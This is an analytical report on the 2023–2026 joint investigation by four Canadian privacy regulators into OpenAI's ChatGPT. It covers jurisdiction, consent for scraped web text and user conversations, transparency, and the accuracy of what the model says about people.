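# The Canadian privacy regulators' joint investigation of OpenAI's ChatGPT

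## How the investigation began and how it was run

Between 2023 and 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators investigated whether OpenAI had broken privacy law in building and releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 6 May 2026, they reported that OpenAI had broken the law in how it handled personal information for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation opened. The federal regulator accepted the company's changes and promises as a conditional remedy. Quebec's regulator accepted them only on some points, and the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta did not accept them.

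OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI trained its models mostly on text from the web, much of which is about people. Under Canadian law, any information about an identifiable individual is personal information, even if it is public. A company generally needs an appropriate purpose and the person's consent to collect it.

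### From one complaint to four investigations

On 4 April 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator headed by Philippe Dufresne, announced that it was investigating OpenAI (*OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT*, 2023). It was acting on a single complaint, from a person who alleged that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The brief announcement gave no further details.

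In May 2023 the OPC closed that complaint, and the OPC and three provincial regulators each began an investigation on their own initiative. The provincial regulators were the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (CAI) and the information and privacy commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta. The four offices ran their investigations jointly, partly to pool expertise and partly to avoid duplicating work for themselves and OpenAI. Because the regulators had started these investigations themselves, the inquiry no longer depended on what had happened to one person's data. The offices still used the word "complaint" in 2026, but they were referring to the complaints they had initiated.

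Dufresne announced the joint investigation on 25 May 2023 in a speech to privacy professionals. *OPC announces investigation of OpenAI at IAPP CPS 2023* (LaCasse, 2023) reports that he described the work as in its "early stages" and said OpenAI was cooperating. In *OPC to investigate ChatGPT jointly with provincial privacy authorities* (2023), published the same day, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said the offices would examine whether OpenAI had valid consent, whether its purposes were appropriate, whether it collected no more than those purposes needed, and whether it had met its duties on openness, access, accuracy and accountability. The offices later added the question of how long OpenAI keeps personal information.

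The investigation then produced little public news for almost three years. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists no event in the case between the May 2023 announcement and the May 2026 findings. The findings themselves, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), describe some of what happened in between. Investigators tested ChatGPT in a laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024. In December 2023, Canada's privacy authorities published principles for generative AI, which the four offices later used to explain what they expected of OpenAI. OpenAI told the CAI about a new commitment as late as 24 March 2026, six weeks before the investigation ended.

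After gathering evidence, the offices sent OpenAI a Preliminary Report with provisional findings and recommendations, and met the company several times to discuss it. In its final written reply, OpenAI maintained that it already complied with the four laws in most respects and described privacy measures it had recently introduced. The offices considered this reply before releasing their findings at a news conference on 6 May 2026. A media advisory from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada listed the speakers as Dufresne, Naomi Ayotte for the CAI, Michael Harvey for British Columbia and Diane McLeod for Alberta.

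### Four laws and seven questions

Each office applied its own statute. The OPC enforces the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for the private sector. The CAI enforces Quebec's Private Sector Act, and the British Columbia and Alberta offices each enforce their own province's Personal Information Protection Act. The federal government has declared all three provincial Acts "substantially similar" to PIPEDA, so they generally replace it for a private company's activities within the province. The four laws still treat consent differently, which largely explains why the offices reached different conclusions.

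Unlike the three provincial offices, which can issue binding orders, the OPC can only make recommendations, as the offices acknowledge in a footnote to *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the edition of the same findings from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta.

The offices put seven questions about OpenAI:

1. Did it collect, use and disclose personal information for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate, and only as much as those purposes needed?
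2. Did it obtain valid consent?
3. Was it open about its practices?
4. Did it take reasonable steps to make what ChatGPT generates about people accurate enough for its purpose?
5. Could people see and correct their personal information? (The offices dealt with deletion here as well.)
6. Did it have proper rules for keeping and destroying personal information?
7. Did it take responsibility for the personal information under its control?

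The regulators answer each question in fixed terms. "Not well-founded" means that the office found no breach. "Well-founded and conditionally resolved" means that the company broke the law, but the regulator accepts its measures and commitments as a remedy, provided the company carries them out. "Well-founded and unresolved" means that the company broke the law and the regulator does not accept that the company has remedied the breach. An office can give different answers to different questions, as the CAI did. The CAI also made no finding on openness or accuracy because of the wording of Quebec's law.

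### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two stages, starting with pre-training. In this stage, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words converted into numbers, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Each round adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that represent the statistical relations between tokens. OpenAI told the offices that the pre-training text ran to trillions of words. More than 99% of it came from publicly accessible web pages, and OpenAI licensed the rest from media outlets and other suppliers. Some of the web text came through third parties such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI also collects pages with its own crawler, GPTBot.

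Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text, and fine-tuning then makes it behave like an assistant. Human trainers wrote examples of ideal replies and ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, so that OpenAI could adjust the model's weights to favour the answers the trainers preferred. OpenAI also used a portion of users' conversations with ChatGPT, after detaching them from the users' accounts and filtering out certain identifiers.

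So personal information could enter at both stages. Someone who had never used ChatGPT could be in the web text because of an old forum post, possibly written by someone else, while a user could be in the fine-tuning data because of what they typed into the chatbot. The finished model writes its reply one token at a time, often but not always choosing the most likely one, so a fluent sentence about a real person can be false.

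### What the offices could examine

The offices investigated only ChatGPT as it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did not assess later models, OpenAI's image and video generators, or anything customers build on OpenAI's models. In the full findings, they wrote that their conclusions "may still be relevant" to other products if OpenAI develops them in a similar way. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's shorter *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) omits this condition and states that the findings "are still relevant". The more careful wording seems the better guide, since the offices did not test the later models.

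OpenAI retired the models under investigation, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, while the investigation was still running. It applied the new measures described in its reply only to later models. The offices therefore looked for breaches in the older models but judged the new measures in later ones, which they had not tested.

Most of the regulators' evidence came from OpenAI. The company's lawyers sent long written submissions, including the results of OpenAI's own evaluations of its privacy measures. Investigators interviewed several employees in San Francisco, by video, and at the OPC's offices in Gatineau, Quebec. They also ran laboratory tests independently of OpenAI, but could only use ChatGPT as a customer would. They created accounts, noted how often accuracy warnings appeared, tried the data export tool, and tested how OpenAI distinguishes public figures from private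 people. The offices also read press reports and research papers, which they said they used for context and illustration, not as evidence for their findings.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners asked to access and examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations. As a result, the offices wrote, they could not directly assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked in pre-training. For instance, OpenAI said it had removed duplicate text and certain kinds of website, such as adult sites and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details about individuals. The offices could not check how much personal information this had kept out.

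The case could proceed despite the refusal because OpenAI acknowledged that it collects, uses and discloses personal information, and the offices treated this acknowledgement as evidence. OpenAI also confirmed that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children. From these admissions the offices concluded that the training data "necessarily included" sensitive information. That inference is sound, but the admissions are much weaker evidence of how much sensitive information there was, and OpenAI never disclosed the exact size of the datasets.

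Several points in OpenAI's favour also depend on its own statements, though the offices did not attribute these gaps to the refusal. The offices could not verify that licensed text made up less than 1% of the pre-training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had blocked private or sensitive information in 98% and 100% of cases in an internal evaluation, but offered no corroboration. It also said it periodically reviewed whether it still needed its training data, but supplied no internal policy to show this.

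### OpenAI's challenge to the offices' authority

OpenAI also argued that much of the matter was outside the regulators' jurisdiction. Its broadest objection was that Canadian privacy law could not apply to anything it did before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 because, it said, it had no establishment, employees or other real link to Canada until then. If the objection had succeeded, the case would have excluded the collection of training text for the original ChatGPT, which had to happen before the launch.

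PIPEDA applies to a foreign organisation that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, a test developed by the courts. The offices easily established this connection for the period after ChatGPT's launch. By January 2024 ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada and several hundred thousand paying subscribers, all subject to OpenAI's terms of service. The offices also cited a 2017 Federal Court ruling, *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*, to support the point that PIPEDA can apply to a website operator with no physical presence in Canada.

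ChatGPT had no Canadian users before its launch, so the offices relied on two other facts to link its earlier development to Canada. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had developed ChatGPT partly with personal information about people in Canada or from Canadian sources, and the offices regarded that development as inseparable from the commercial service that followed. Second, OpenAI had kept the datasets and was still training models on them. The CAI added that an invasion of privacy happens where the affected person lives, so the residence of people in Quebec is a sufficient link. The retained data is probably the strongest basis, because it makes the dispute about present use rather than past collection.

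OpenAI also argued that the laws do not cover ChatGPT's outputs when users generate them for personal or domestic purposes. Some of the four laws contain such an exemption, but the offices replied that it protects only individuals acting exclusively for those purposes, not organisations engaged in commerce. A person who asks ChatGPT for help with a wedding speech may well qualify, but OpenAI does not, because it sells subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models.

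OpenAI's last objection concerned only British Columbia, whose Act does not apply to the handling of personal information "if the federal Act applies" to it. OpenAI argued that the OPC and the British Columbia commissioner therefore could not both have authority over the same subject matter. The commissioner pointed to a 2004 federal order that exempts organisations from the relevant part of PIPEDA for what they do within British Columbia. On this reading, the provincial Act covers activity inside the province and PIPEDA covers the rest, so a company that operates across the provincial boundary can be subject to both regulators at once. The commissioner warned that OpenAI's reading would exclude the province whenever the OPC stepped in.

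This adequately answers the claim that only one regulator can act, but the offices never sorted OpenAI's activities into those that happened within British Columbia and those that crossed its borders. They pointed instead to earlier joint investigations, including one of Facebook in which the Federal Court had upheld British Columbia's part. They also cited a recent judgment of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Clearview is an American company that built a facial recognition service from photographs on the web. The court held on 18 February 2026 that foreign companies cannot escape Canadian privacy laws when they collect, use and disclose Canadians' personal information (Thompson and Macklin, 2026, *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law*).

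Both precedents were still under challenge at the Supreme Court of Canada when the offices reported in May 2026. The court had heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March but had not yet ruled. Clearview was seeking permission to appeal, and the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* shows that the company filed its reply on 1 June.

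## Purpose and consent for web pages and users' conversations

The offices accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose for handling personal information. The CAI, whose law requires a purpose to be legitimate, real and important, agreed. It also accepted that a model has to be trained on personal information in sentences, partly so that it can recognise and refuse requests for someone's private details. But all four offices concluded in their joint findings that OpenAI had taken more personal information from the web than training required.

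OpenAI replied that it knew of no case in which Canadian privacy commissioners had faulted the handling of publicly accessible information without also faulting the purpose. The offices cited an OPC case about RateMDs, a website where patients review doctors. In that case, the OPC held that a practice can be inappropriate even if the overall purpose is not.

### Whether OpenAI could have collected less

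Proportionality depends on how the harm to privacy compares with the benefit, and on whether a less intrusive method would have worked as well at a comparable cost. OpenAI said no such method existed. It argued that its models needed informal writing, such as forum threads and casual exchanges, because edited prose does not show how people talk. It also said that synthetic data could not replace this writing, and that removing all personal information was technically impossible without damaging the models. OpenAI described the processing as harmless because nobody was looking for particular people, the text was not indexed by name, and the software turned it all into tokens. The point about tokens is weak, since ChatGPT turns tokens back into readable text every time it answers.

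The offices accepted that a large and varied body of text helps a model. But late in the investigation, OpenAI told them it had built an internal filtering tool that detects and masks identifying details before training. OpenAI said the tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, so it can mask a celebrity's home address and keep a business address. The offices reasoned that if OpenAI could do this now, then "with innovation and forethought" it could have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less intrusively, at comparable cost and with comparable results.

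This is the weakest step in the finding. A tool that works today shows that the problem can be solved, but not that anyone could have built such a tool before November 2022 or afforded to run it over trillions of words. The offices conceded that OpenAI may have faced "technological hurdles". OpenAI also mentioned fine-tuning the tool, which suggests that the tool is a trained model and may depend on later advances.

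Other evidence supports the finding better. When OpenAI trained the older models, it was already filtering users' conversations with another company's tool. It could also have excluded sites that compile personal details from GPT-3.5's training data, as it did for GPT-4, and children's sites from the data for both. None of these steps required new technology. Excluding forums and social media would have made the models somewhat worse at handling ordinary speech, but OpenAI had cruder options than the new tool and used few of them on the web text.

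The tool's performance matters even more for later models, because the OPC's acceptance of them relies on it. All the published test results come from OpenAI. On an open-source benchmark called PII Masking 300k, the tool found 98–99% of the personal details, with a false positive rate of 3–6% (text that it wrongly flagged as personal). OpenAI got these scores after fine-tuning the tool on a small part of the same benchmark, so they probably overstate how well it works on unfamiliar web pages. In a second test, on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts that professional annotators had labelled, OpenAI reported "substantial alignment with human judgment" and a large improvement on the older filter.

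If the training text held a billion personal details and the tool did as well there as on the benchmark, catching 98 to 99% of them, it would still miss 10 to 20 million. Masking a name may also fail to hide a person's identity if the next sentence gives their town, job and rare disease. OpenAI says the tool can remove the identifiers that link such facts to someone, but the benchmark scores do not show how often it does this in a long, rambling post.

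### OpenAI's case for implied consent

A proper purpose does not replace consent. Express consent is an explicit statement or act. Implied consent, which PIPEDA allows in some situations, is inferred from the circumstances. Guidelines from the OPC, British Columbia and Alberta generally require express consent when information is sensitive, when its use would surprise the person, or when a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. OpenAI relied on implied consent for everything it took from websites and licensed datasets.

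OpenAI first cited the social benefit of AI, which it called "dramatic", and the need for huge amounts of text. The offices largely accepted both points when they discussed purpose, but a benefit to society does not replace the consent of the person concerned. PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta Acts require organisations to have that consent unless the legislature has written an exception. The offices said any new exception for AI would have to come from Parliament and the provincial legislatures.

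OpenAI argued that it could not notify people individually, because it could not identify or find them in raw text. That is surely true of most of them, but it also means they had no real chance to refuse, even though OpenAI's preferred form of consent relied on people being able to opt out. The company suggested that some people might have read about ChatGPT in the news and gone to its website to learn more. The offices called this speculative, and noted that by then OpenAI would already have collected the information.

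The strongest part of the case concerned what people expect to happen to their posts. People who post on the open web know that strangers and search engines can read it, and crawlers have copied web pages for decades. OpenAI cited an Alberta court ruling on Clearview, the facial recognition company, in which the judge observed that someone who posts without privacy settings expects search engines to index the post. The offices agreed that such a person has a weaker expectation of privacy, but maintained that the person still has some. A search engine in 2022 led people to a page, whereas ChatGPT wrote new text and could invent facts about the people who had posted. The overview from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada calls training on such posts "extremely novel, and not widely understood, at the time". Some of the posts were decades old, and people who edit or delete a post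 can't control copies that others have already made.

The argument for implied consent is even weaker for information in other people's posts, because a person cannot signal consent through a post they did not write and may never have seen. OpenAI said it could reasonably assume that anything openly accessible had been lawfully published, and that the law offers remedies when it has not. The offices refused to assume this. For these reasons, and because the data included health details, political opinions and information about children, the OPC, British Columbia and Alberta rejected implied consent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

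### "Publicly accessible" and "publicly available"

PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta Acts waive consent for "publicly available" information, but regulations limit this exemption to particular classes of source, so it does not cover every open web page. British Columbia's list includes directories, registries and publications, but not social media or search engines. Alberta's rule requires that one can reasonably assume the person provided the information. Indiscriminate scraping fails that condition because it also collects what people write about each other. OpenAI argued only that the exemption might cover some of its licensed material, such as newspaper archives, which was a tiny share of the training text.

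The Clearview ruling, which the Court of King's Bench of Alberta released on 8 May 2025, helps OpenAI more on this point than on implied consent. According to Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta*, the court found the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" reasonable. But *Alberta Court Finds Sections of Privacy Law Unconstitutional* (Ahmad, Cassell and Walker, 2025) explains that the court also found that this narrow exemption, together with the consent requirement, violated freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025), the court still refused to quash the order against Clearview, which had also challenged the finding that it lacked a reasonable purpose. So a wider exemption would remove a company's need for consent but would not excuse overbroad collection.

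In legal commentary on Mondaq, *Alberta Judgment Opens the Door to the Legitimization of Data Scraping* reads the Alberta ruling as a step towards legitimising AI training on open web data. *Alberta Privacy Law Unconstitutional*, also on Mondaq, calls the ruling strong support for the view that PIPEDA's own exemption is unconstitutional, but notes that it does not bind the federal commissioner. British Columbia's Supreme Court disagreed with the Alberta court on the constitutional question, according to Miller Thomson's *Recent decision marks a new era for Alberta's privacy laws*. In February 2026, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the finding that the faces Clearview had scraped were not "publicly available".

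The Alberta ruling is under appeal. *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a page that the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta has kept updated, lists a hearing for 9 October 2026. There was no sign of a published judgment by early December.

Quebec's law has a different exclusion, for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that legitimately informs the public. OpenAI claimed that this exclusion covered its training data in general. The CAI agreed that it might cover datasets from recognised news publishers, but said material must be judged case by case. It used a test from the *Globe24h* case, under which journalism aims to inform a community about issues the community values, involves original production, and follows a discipline meant to give an accurate and fair account. Most of the web does not meet that test. In the CAI's view, ChatGPT does not meet it either,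 because it answers one person's questions by statistical prediction, without editorial judgement or assurance of accuracy.

### How the offices divided over later models

Up to this point the OPC, British Columbia and Alberta had reasoned together. They separated over what OpenAI had changed since.

The OPC accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models, mainly for two reasons. Far more people now use generative AI and have some idea of how companies train it. The filtering tool and OpenAI's other safeguards should also greatly reduce the amount of private people's information in the data. The OPC took into account OpenAI's promises to explain its practices better as well. It acknowledged that some information about private people would remain, including old posts and posts by others, but expected this to be a small subset.

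British Columbia and Alberta replied that their statutes do not allow this. In British Columbia, "implicit" consent requires an obvious purpose, and the person must voluntarily provide the information to the organisation for that purpose. Alberta's "deemed" consent likewise requires the person to provide the information voluntarily, and it must be reasonable to do so. Both Acts also allow consent by notice, but the organisation must tell people what it intends and give them a fair chance to decline. People whose words a crawler copies have not provided them to OpenAI or received notice from it, even if the public is familiar with AI and OpenAI filters the data well.

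The two provincial offices declined to decide whether later models, which they had not examined, meet these requirements. Yet in their conclusion they wrote that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data. If that is right, it is hard to see how any model trained on scraped personal information could comply.

Quebec's CAI took a third position. It thought a reasonable, well-informed person knows that others may reuse what they post. It accepted that a website's terms could inform people clearly enough for them to consent to AI training, but said this depends on the site, the person's age and who wrote the post. OpenAI had not documented any of this. The CAI wanted OpenAI to check how each source had informed people or obtained their consent, and to leave material out when in doubt. It found OpenAI's current contracts with suppliers of licensed data compliant, unless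 contrary evidence emerges.

A hypothetical case shows how far apart these positions are. In 2009 a man posts on an open forum for carers that his sister Marie has multiple sclerosis, giving her name and town. Marie never sees the post. Years later a crawler copies it and OpenAI trains a model on it.

Under PIPEDA, OpenAI needed Marie's express consent to use the post for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the post concerns her health and she could not have expected this use. For a later model, the tool should mask her name. If the tool misses it, then under the OPC's reasoning she is one of the few people whose information remains, and she has impliedly consented to the post's use even though she does not know the post exists.

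If OpenAI collects a post by Marie's brother about her illness, the consent rules depend on where she lives. In British Columbia or Alberta, she has not consented, because she did not give OpenAI the information and it did not notify her. Masking her name before training would not fix this, since OpenAI still collects and keeps the unfiltered page. In Quebec, OpenAI has obtained sensitive information from a third party and would have to check whether the post was published with her consent. The CAI, Quebec's privacy regulator, wants OpenAI to avoid doubtful sources like this one. If Marie were under 14, OpenAI would also need consent from a parent or tutor.

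Marie's case also shows a gap in the OPC's argument. The offices had rejected implied consent for the older models partly because the public did not know about generative AI when OpenAI trained them, and partly because people who had posted years earlier could not have foreseen it. Growing awareness removes only the first objection, since later models can learn from the same old posts. The OPC's argument therefore depends mostly on the filter, which reduces the risk to people but does not tell them what they have agreed to.

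The Canadian privacy scholar Teresa Scassa (2026) wrote in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that implied consent here "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the OPC was using it as a substitute for "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that lets organisations process personal data without consent, subject to explicit safeguards. Canadian law has no such ground. She mainly criticised the outdated law, though, and saw real value in a negotiated result that secures changes from OpenAI and probably avoids litigation.

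MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT* reads the OPC's position more favourably, as a demand for real safeguards that changing social norms cannot replace. That is a fair account of the conditions the OPC attached, but Scassa's objection still stands, because safeguards can make a use acceptable without making it consensual. British Columbia and Alberta have the stronger argument on the wording of their own Acts. The OPC's result may be more workable, but it would have a firmer basis in a statute that expressly provided for it.

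### Consent for users' conversations

ChatGPT users deal with OpenAI directly. The offices found that training on their conversations was proportionate because OpenAI had reduced the risk enough for the benefits to justify it. The company detached the chats from accounts, filtered them, used only a small subset, and told its human reviewers to exclude personal information.

The OPC and the British Columbia and Alberta offices nevertheless found the consent invalid. People can be entitled to hear about a practice and refuse it even when its overall risk is low. The filter removed certain identifiers but left opinions and personal characteristics, so a user's remark about a friend's sexuality or health could get through. Many early users did not realise that their chats might be used to train a model or that human reviewers might read them. The three offices concluded that OpenAI had needed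 express consent.

OpenAI pointed to its notice, which told users not to share sensitive information and warned that chats "may be reviewed and used to train our models". Investigators found that the notice appeared only once, when a person created an account. People using ChatGPT without an account saw it only after receiving an answer to their first prompt. OpenAI added that account holders had to click a button to continue, and that its privacy policy and help pages gave the details. The three offices did not think a single notice at sign-up was enough.

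The opt-out was worse. From April 2023 users could turn off training on their conversations in their settings, but until April 2024 they lost their chat history if they did. The offices called this "forced action", a deceptive design that makes people accept one thing to keep another. OpenAI reported that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. That is weak evidence of what users wanted, because opting out meant losing their chat history and few of them knew they had the choice. Some people using ChatGPT in a phone's browser without an account could not find the setting until OpenAI fixed the fault on 4 November 2025.

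The OPC again accepted implied consent for future models, citing the same wider awareness and better filtering. British Columbia and Alberta made no finding on the new measures for conversations because scraped web data remained their main concern. Their Acts should be easier to satisfy for conversations, because users provide the text to OpenAI themselves and OpenAI can show them a clear notice and a way to decline before their first message.

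When ChatGPT repeats personal information in an answer, it discloses that information. The three offices required express consent for this too if the information was sensitive or its disclosure was unexpected. OpenAI had trained the models to withhold private details such as home addresses, but it had no measure of how often they repeated opinions or rumours about people.

Quebec's regulator, the CAI, reached a different conclusion about the notice. It first considered the notice inadequate for all users. After OpenAI showed what account holders and people who had downloaded the app saw on screen, the CAI found their consent valid. It still found the notice inadequate for people using the free web version without an account, because it appeared after the first message.

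Quebec's Private Sector Act has a rule that the other three laws lack. Section 9.1, in force since 22 September 2023, requires technological services offered to the public to start with their privacy settings at the most protective level. OpenAI left ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting on by default. So even if a Quebec account holder had given valid consent to training, OpenAI would still have broken the law through this default.

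OpenAI argued that users had made an active choice by clicking "continue" and accepting its terms. The CAI answered that users had only been given a choice about using ChatGPT, while the legislature wanted them to have a choice about the setting. OpenAI also claimed an exception for secondary uses of data, but the CAI held that the exception could not apply earlier, when the data is collected.

OpenAI's best argument was that the word *confidentialité* in the French text of the Act means keeping information from outsiders, not limiting what a company does with it internally. A ministerial memorandum from the time of the bill gives this some support, since it describes privacy settings as "primarily" about data sharing. The CAI replied that "primarily" does not mean "only", and that the English text says "privacy setting". It added that OpenAI would lose even on the narrow reading, because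 a model trained on one person's chats can sometimes reveal their contents to another user.

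## Transparency, accuracy and access to one's own information

The OPC accepted implied consent for later models partly because the public now knows more about how companies train them, and much of that knowledge has to come from the companies. PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta Acts require organisations to be open about how they handle personal information, and the three offices found that OpenAI had not been open enough about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The CAI made no finding on this point but encouraged OpenAI to follow the joint recommendations.

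### What OpenAI disclosed about its training data

*Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), Alberta's edition of the joint findings, assesses OpenAI partly against the privacy authorities' December 2023 principles for generative AI. Under these principles, a developer should tell people what personal information it collects at each stage, and how, when and why. It should publish documentation on its datasets, including their sources, its legal authority for using them, any licences and any filtering. It should also make a system's outputs explainable, or state plainly that it cannot.

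The principles appeared a year after ChatGPT's launch, so OpenAI could not have consulted them when it built the older models. But the duty to be open comes from the laws, and the principles only describe how the authorities think it applies to generative AI.

OpenAI had published a privacy policy, terms of use, help pages and research papers. The offices agreed that the policy and help pages were easy to find and mostly in plain language, although the policy had no French version until May 2024. They objected to what OpenAI left out. One help page listed the sources of training data as publicly available information on the internet, information licensed from third parties, and information from users and human trainers. Readers might not realise that this could include something they or someone else had posted years ago on a blog, forum or social network.

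Technical readers learned no more, because OpenAI withheld how it had constructed the dataset from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The offices also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called ChatGPT a "black box", while the company did little to tell users that nobody can fully explain the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI replied that its descriptions matched those of other leading developers. It argued that more detail would place an undue burden on companies and do little to help individuals exercise their rights. The OPC agreed that OpenAI did not have to list every source, but wanted a comprehensive overview of the main categories of content, written so that ordinary people could understand it. It noted that the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach.

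That answers the argument about burden, since writing that the training data includes forums and blogs takes almost no effort. OpenAI also already publishes a *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, though it opens with much the same broad categories. The argument about limited benefit is stronger, because people who know that OpenAI trains on forums still don't know whether it used their posts, and OpenAI usually cannot tell them. Still, people who know about the practice can post less or object, and the OPC's case for implied consent assumes that they know.

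By July 2026 OpenAI had expanded its help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* to mention public forums, blogs and posts. OpenAI now tells readers that it may train on what they post in an open forum, but this example does not cover what other people post about them. OpenAI also still writes that training data "may incidentally include personal information", although the offices had rejected the word "incidental" because OpenAI collects so much personal information.

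OpenAI's technical documents remain brief about training data. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, one sentence describes the data as diverse datasets that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

### How accurate ChatGPT has to be

PIPEDA requires personal information to be as accurate, complete and up to date as its purpose requires. This is fairly easy to apply to a credit bureau, which has a narrow purpose and knows what harm its errors can do. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT because it has countless uses. A mistake about someone that would be embarrassing in a wedding speech could keep them from getting a job if an employer relied on it.

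OpenAI said its purpose was to produce relevant text by predicting the next word. By that standard, almost any fluent answer would be accurate enough. The offices looked at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI's usage policies forbid automating important decisions about employment, finances or essential government services without human review, but people may use ChatGPT to help make such decisions. They may also ask for someone's biography, and a false answer can damage that person's reputation even when the user follows the policies.

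The offices reasoned that users need to know how accurate ChatGPT is about people so that they can judge whether an answer is good enough for their purpose. OpenAI therefore had to measure that accuracy, warn users clearly and give them a way to check, but the offices did not set a minimum accuracy for each use. This approach is workable, but it protects the user better than the person the answer is about. A landlord can read the warning and still believe a false claim about an applicant, who does not see the warning or the claim.

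Alberta's Act sets a similar accuracy standard to PIPEDA's, and the federal and Alberta offices both found a breach. British Columbia's duty is narrower, applying only if an organisation is likely to use the information for a decision affecting the person or to disclose it to another organisation. The province's commissioner therefore found a breach only where such a use or disclosure had occurred, and did not identify a particular case. Businesses also use ChatGPT, so the finding may cover many instances.

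In Quebec, the duty of accuracy applies when a company uses information to make a decision about someone. The CAI made no finding because the evidence did not show that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make such decisions. If an employer rejects an applicant because of a false answer from ChatGPT, the employer is making the decision, so the duty would more naturally fall on the employer.

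### What OpenAI knew about the older models

OpenAI had tested GPT-4's accuracy on nine sets of questions, covering subjects such as history, mathematics, code and business. GPT-4 scored between 70 and 80% across these subjects, where 100% would mean that every answer agreed with an ideal human answer. GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower on average. The offices calculated from these scores that 20 to 50% of ChatGPT's answers were inaccurate, depending on the model and subject.

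OpenAI correctly objected that it had not designed the tests to represent ChatGPT's overall accuracy, or its accuracy about people. But when the offices asked for figures on the latter, OpenAI had none for either model. It cited an outside study in which ChatGPT had a 3% rate of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That study tested how well chatbots summarise a document they are given, which is much easier than answering a question about a person from memory. OpenAI's only tests of the accuracy of personal information dealt with false criminal claims about certain individuals.

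The evidence shows that OpenAI released the older models without knowing how often they were wrong about people. That is enough for the offices' finding, although the evidence does not establish the error rate itself.

Press reports showed how serious the errors could be. An American law professor said that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of sexual harassment and cited an article that did not exist. In the offices' own test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project. When investigators asked it to confirm this, it repeated the claim in a confident tone. The test illustrates why asking ChatGPT to check its own answer is a poor safeguard, although a single test cannot establish how common the problem was.

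ChatGPT gave users little other information for judging the accuracy of its answers. OpenAI permanently displayed a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information, but put it in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the text box. Only some answers included a warning that the model's knowledge ended on a certain date, and the warning sometimes disappeared later in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 never gave sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it had searched the web.

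### Later tests and web search

OpenAI later began publishing results from PersonQA, its test that asks models for publicly accessible facts about individuals, without web search. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% for GPT-oss-20b, a small model, to 70% for GPT-4.5, and averaged 41%. OpenAI did not include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 in these results.

For GPT-5 it switched to other tests and reported hallucination rates instead of accuracy. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about particular people, places and things, while FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. GPT-5-Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, had these rates:

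| Test | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, people, places and things | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore, biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Accuracy about people did not necessarily rise from 41% to over 96%. PersonQA counts only correct answers, so a model that admits it does not know scores the same as one that invents an answer. GPT-oss-20b's score of 15.5% therefore does not mean that all its other answers were false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and tests encourage models to guess for this reason.

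LongFact and FActScore count false claims within long answers, where many of the claims may be easy to get right. Even at a rate of 3.7%, a biography with 40 claims would contain about one and a half false ones on average. FActScore also covers only notable people, who probably appear often in a model's training data. The tests do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong about someone who is not notable, such as a typical job applicant.

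OpenAI also reported that GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its earlier model o3 on the same tests. This is good evidence of progress from o3 to GPT-5-Thinking, but it doesn't show how either model compares with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

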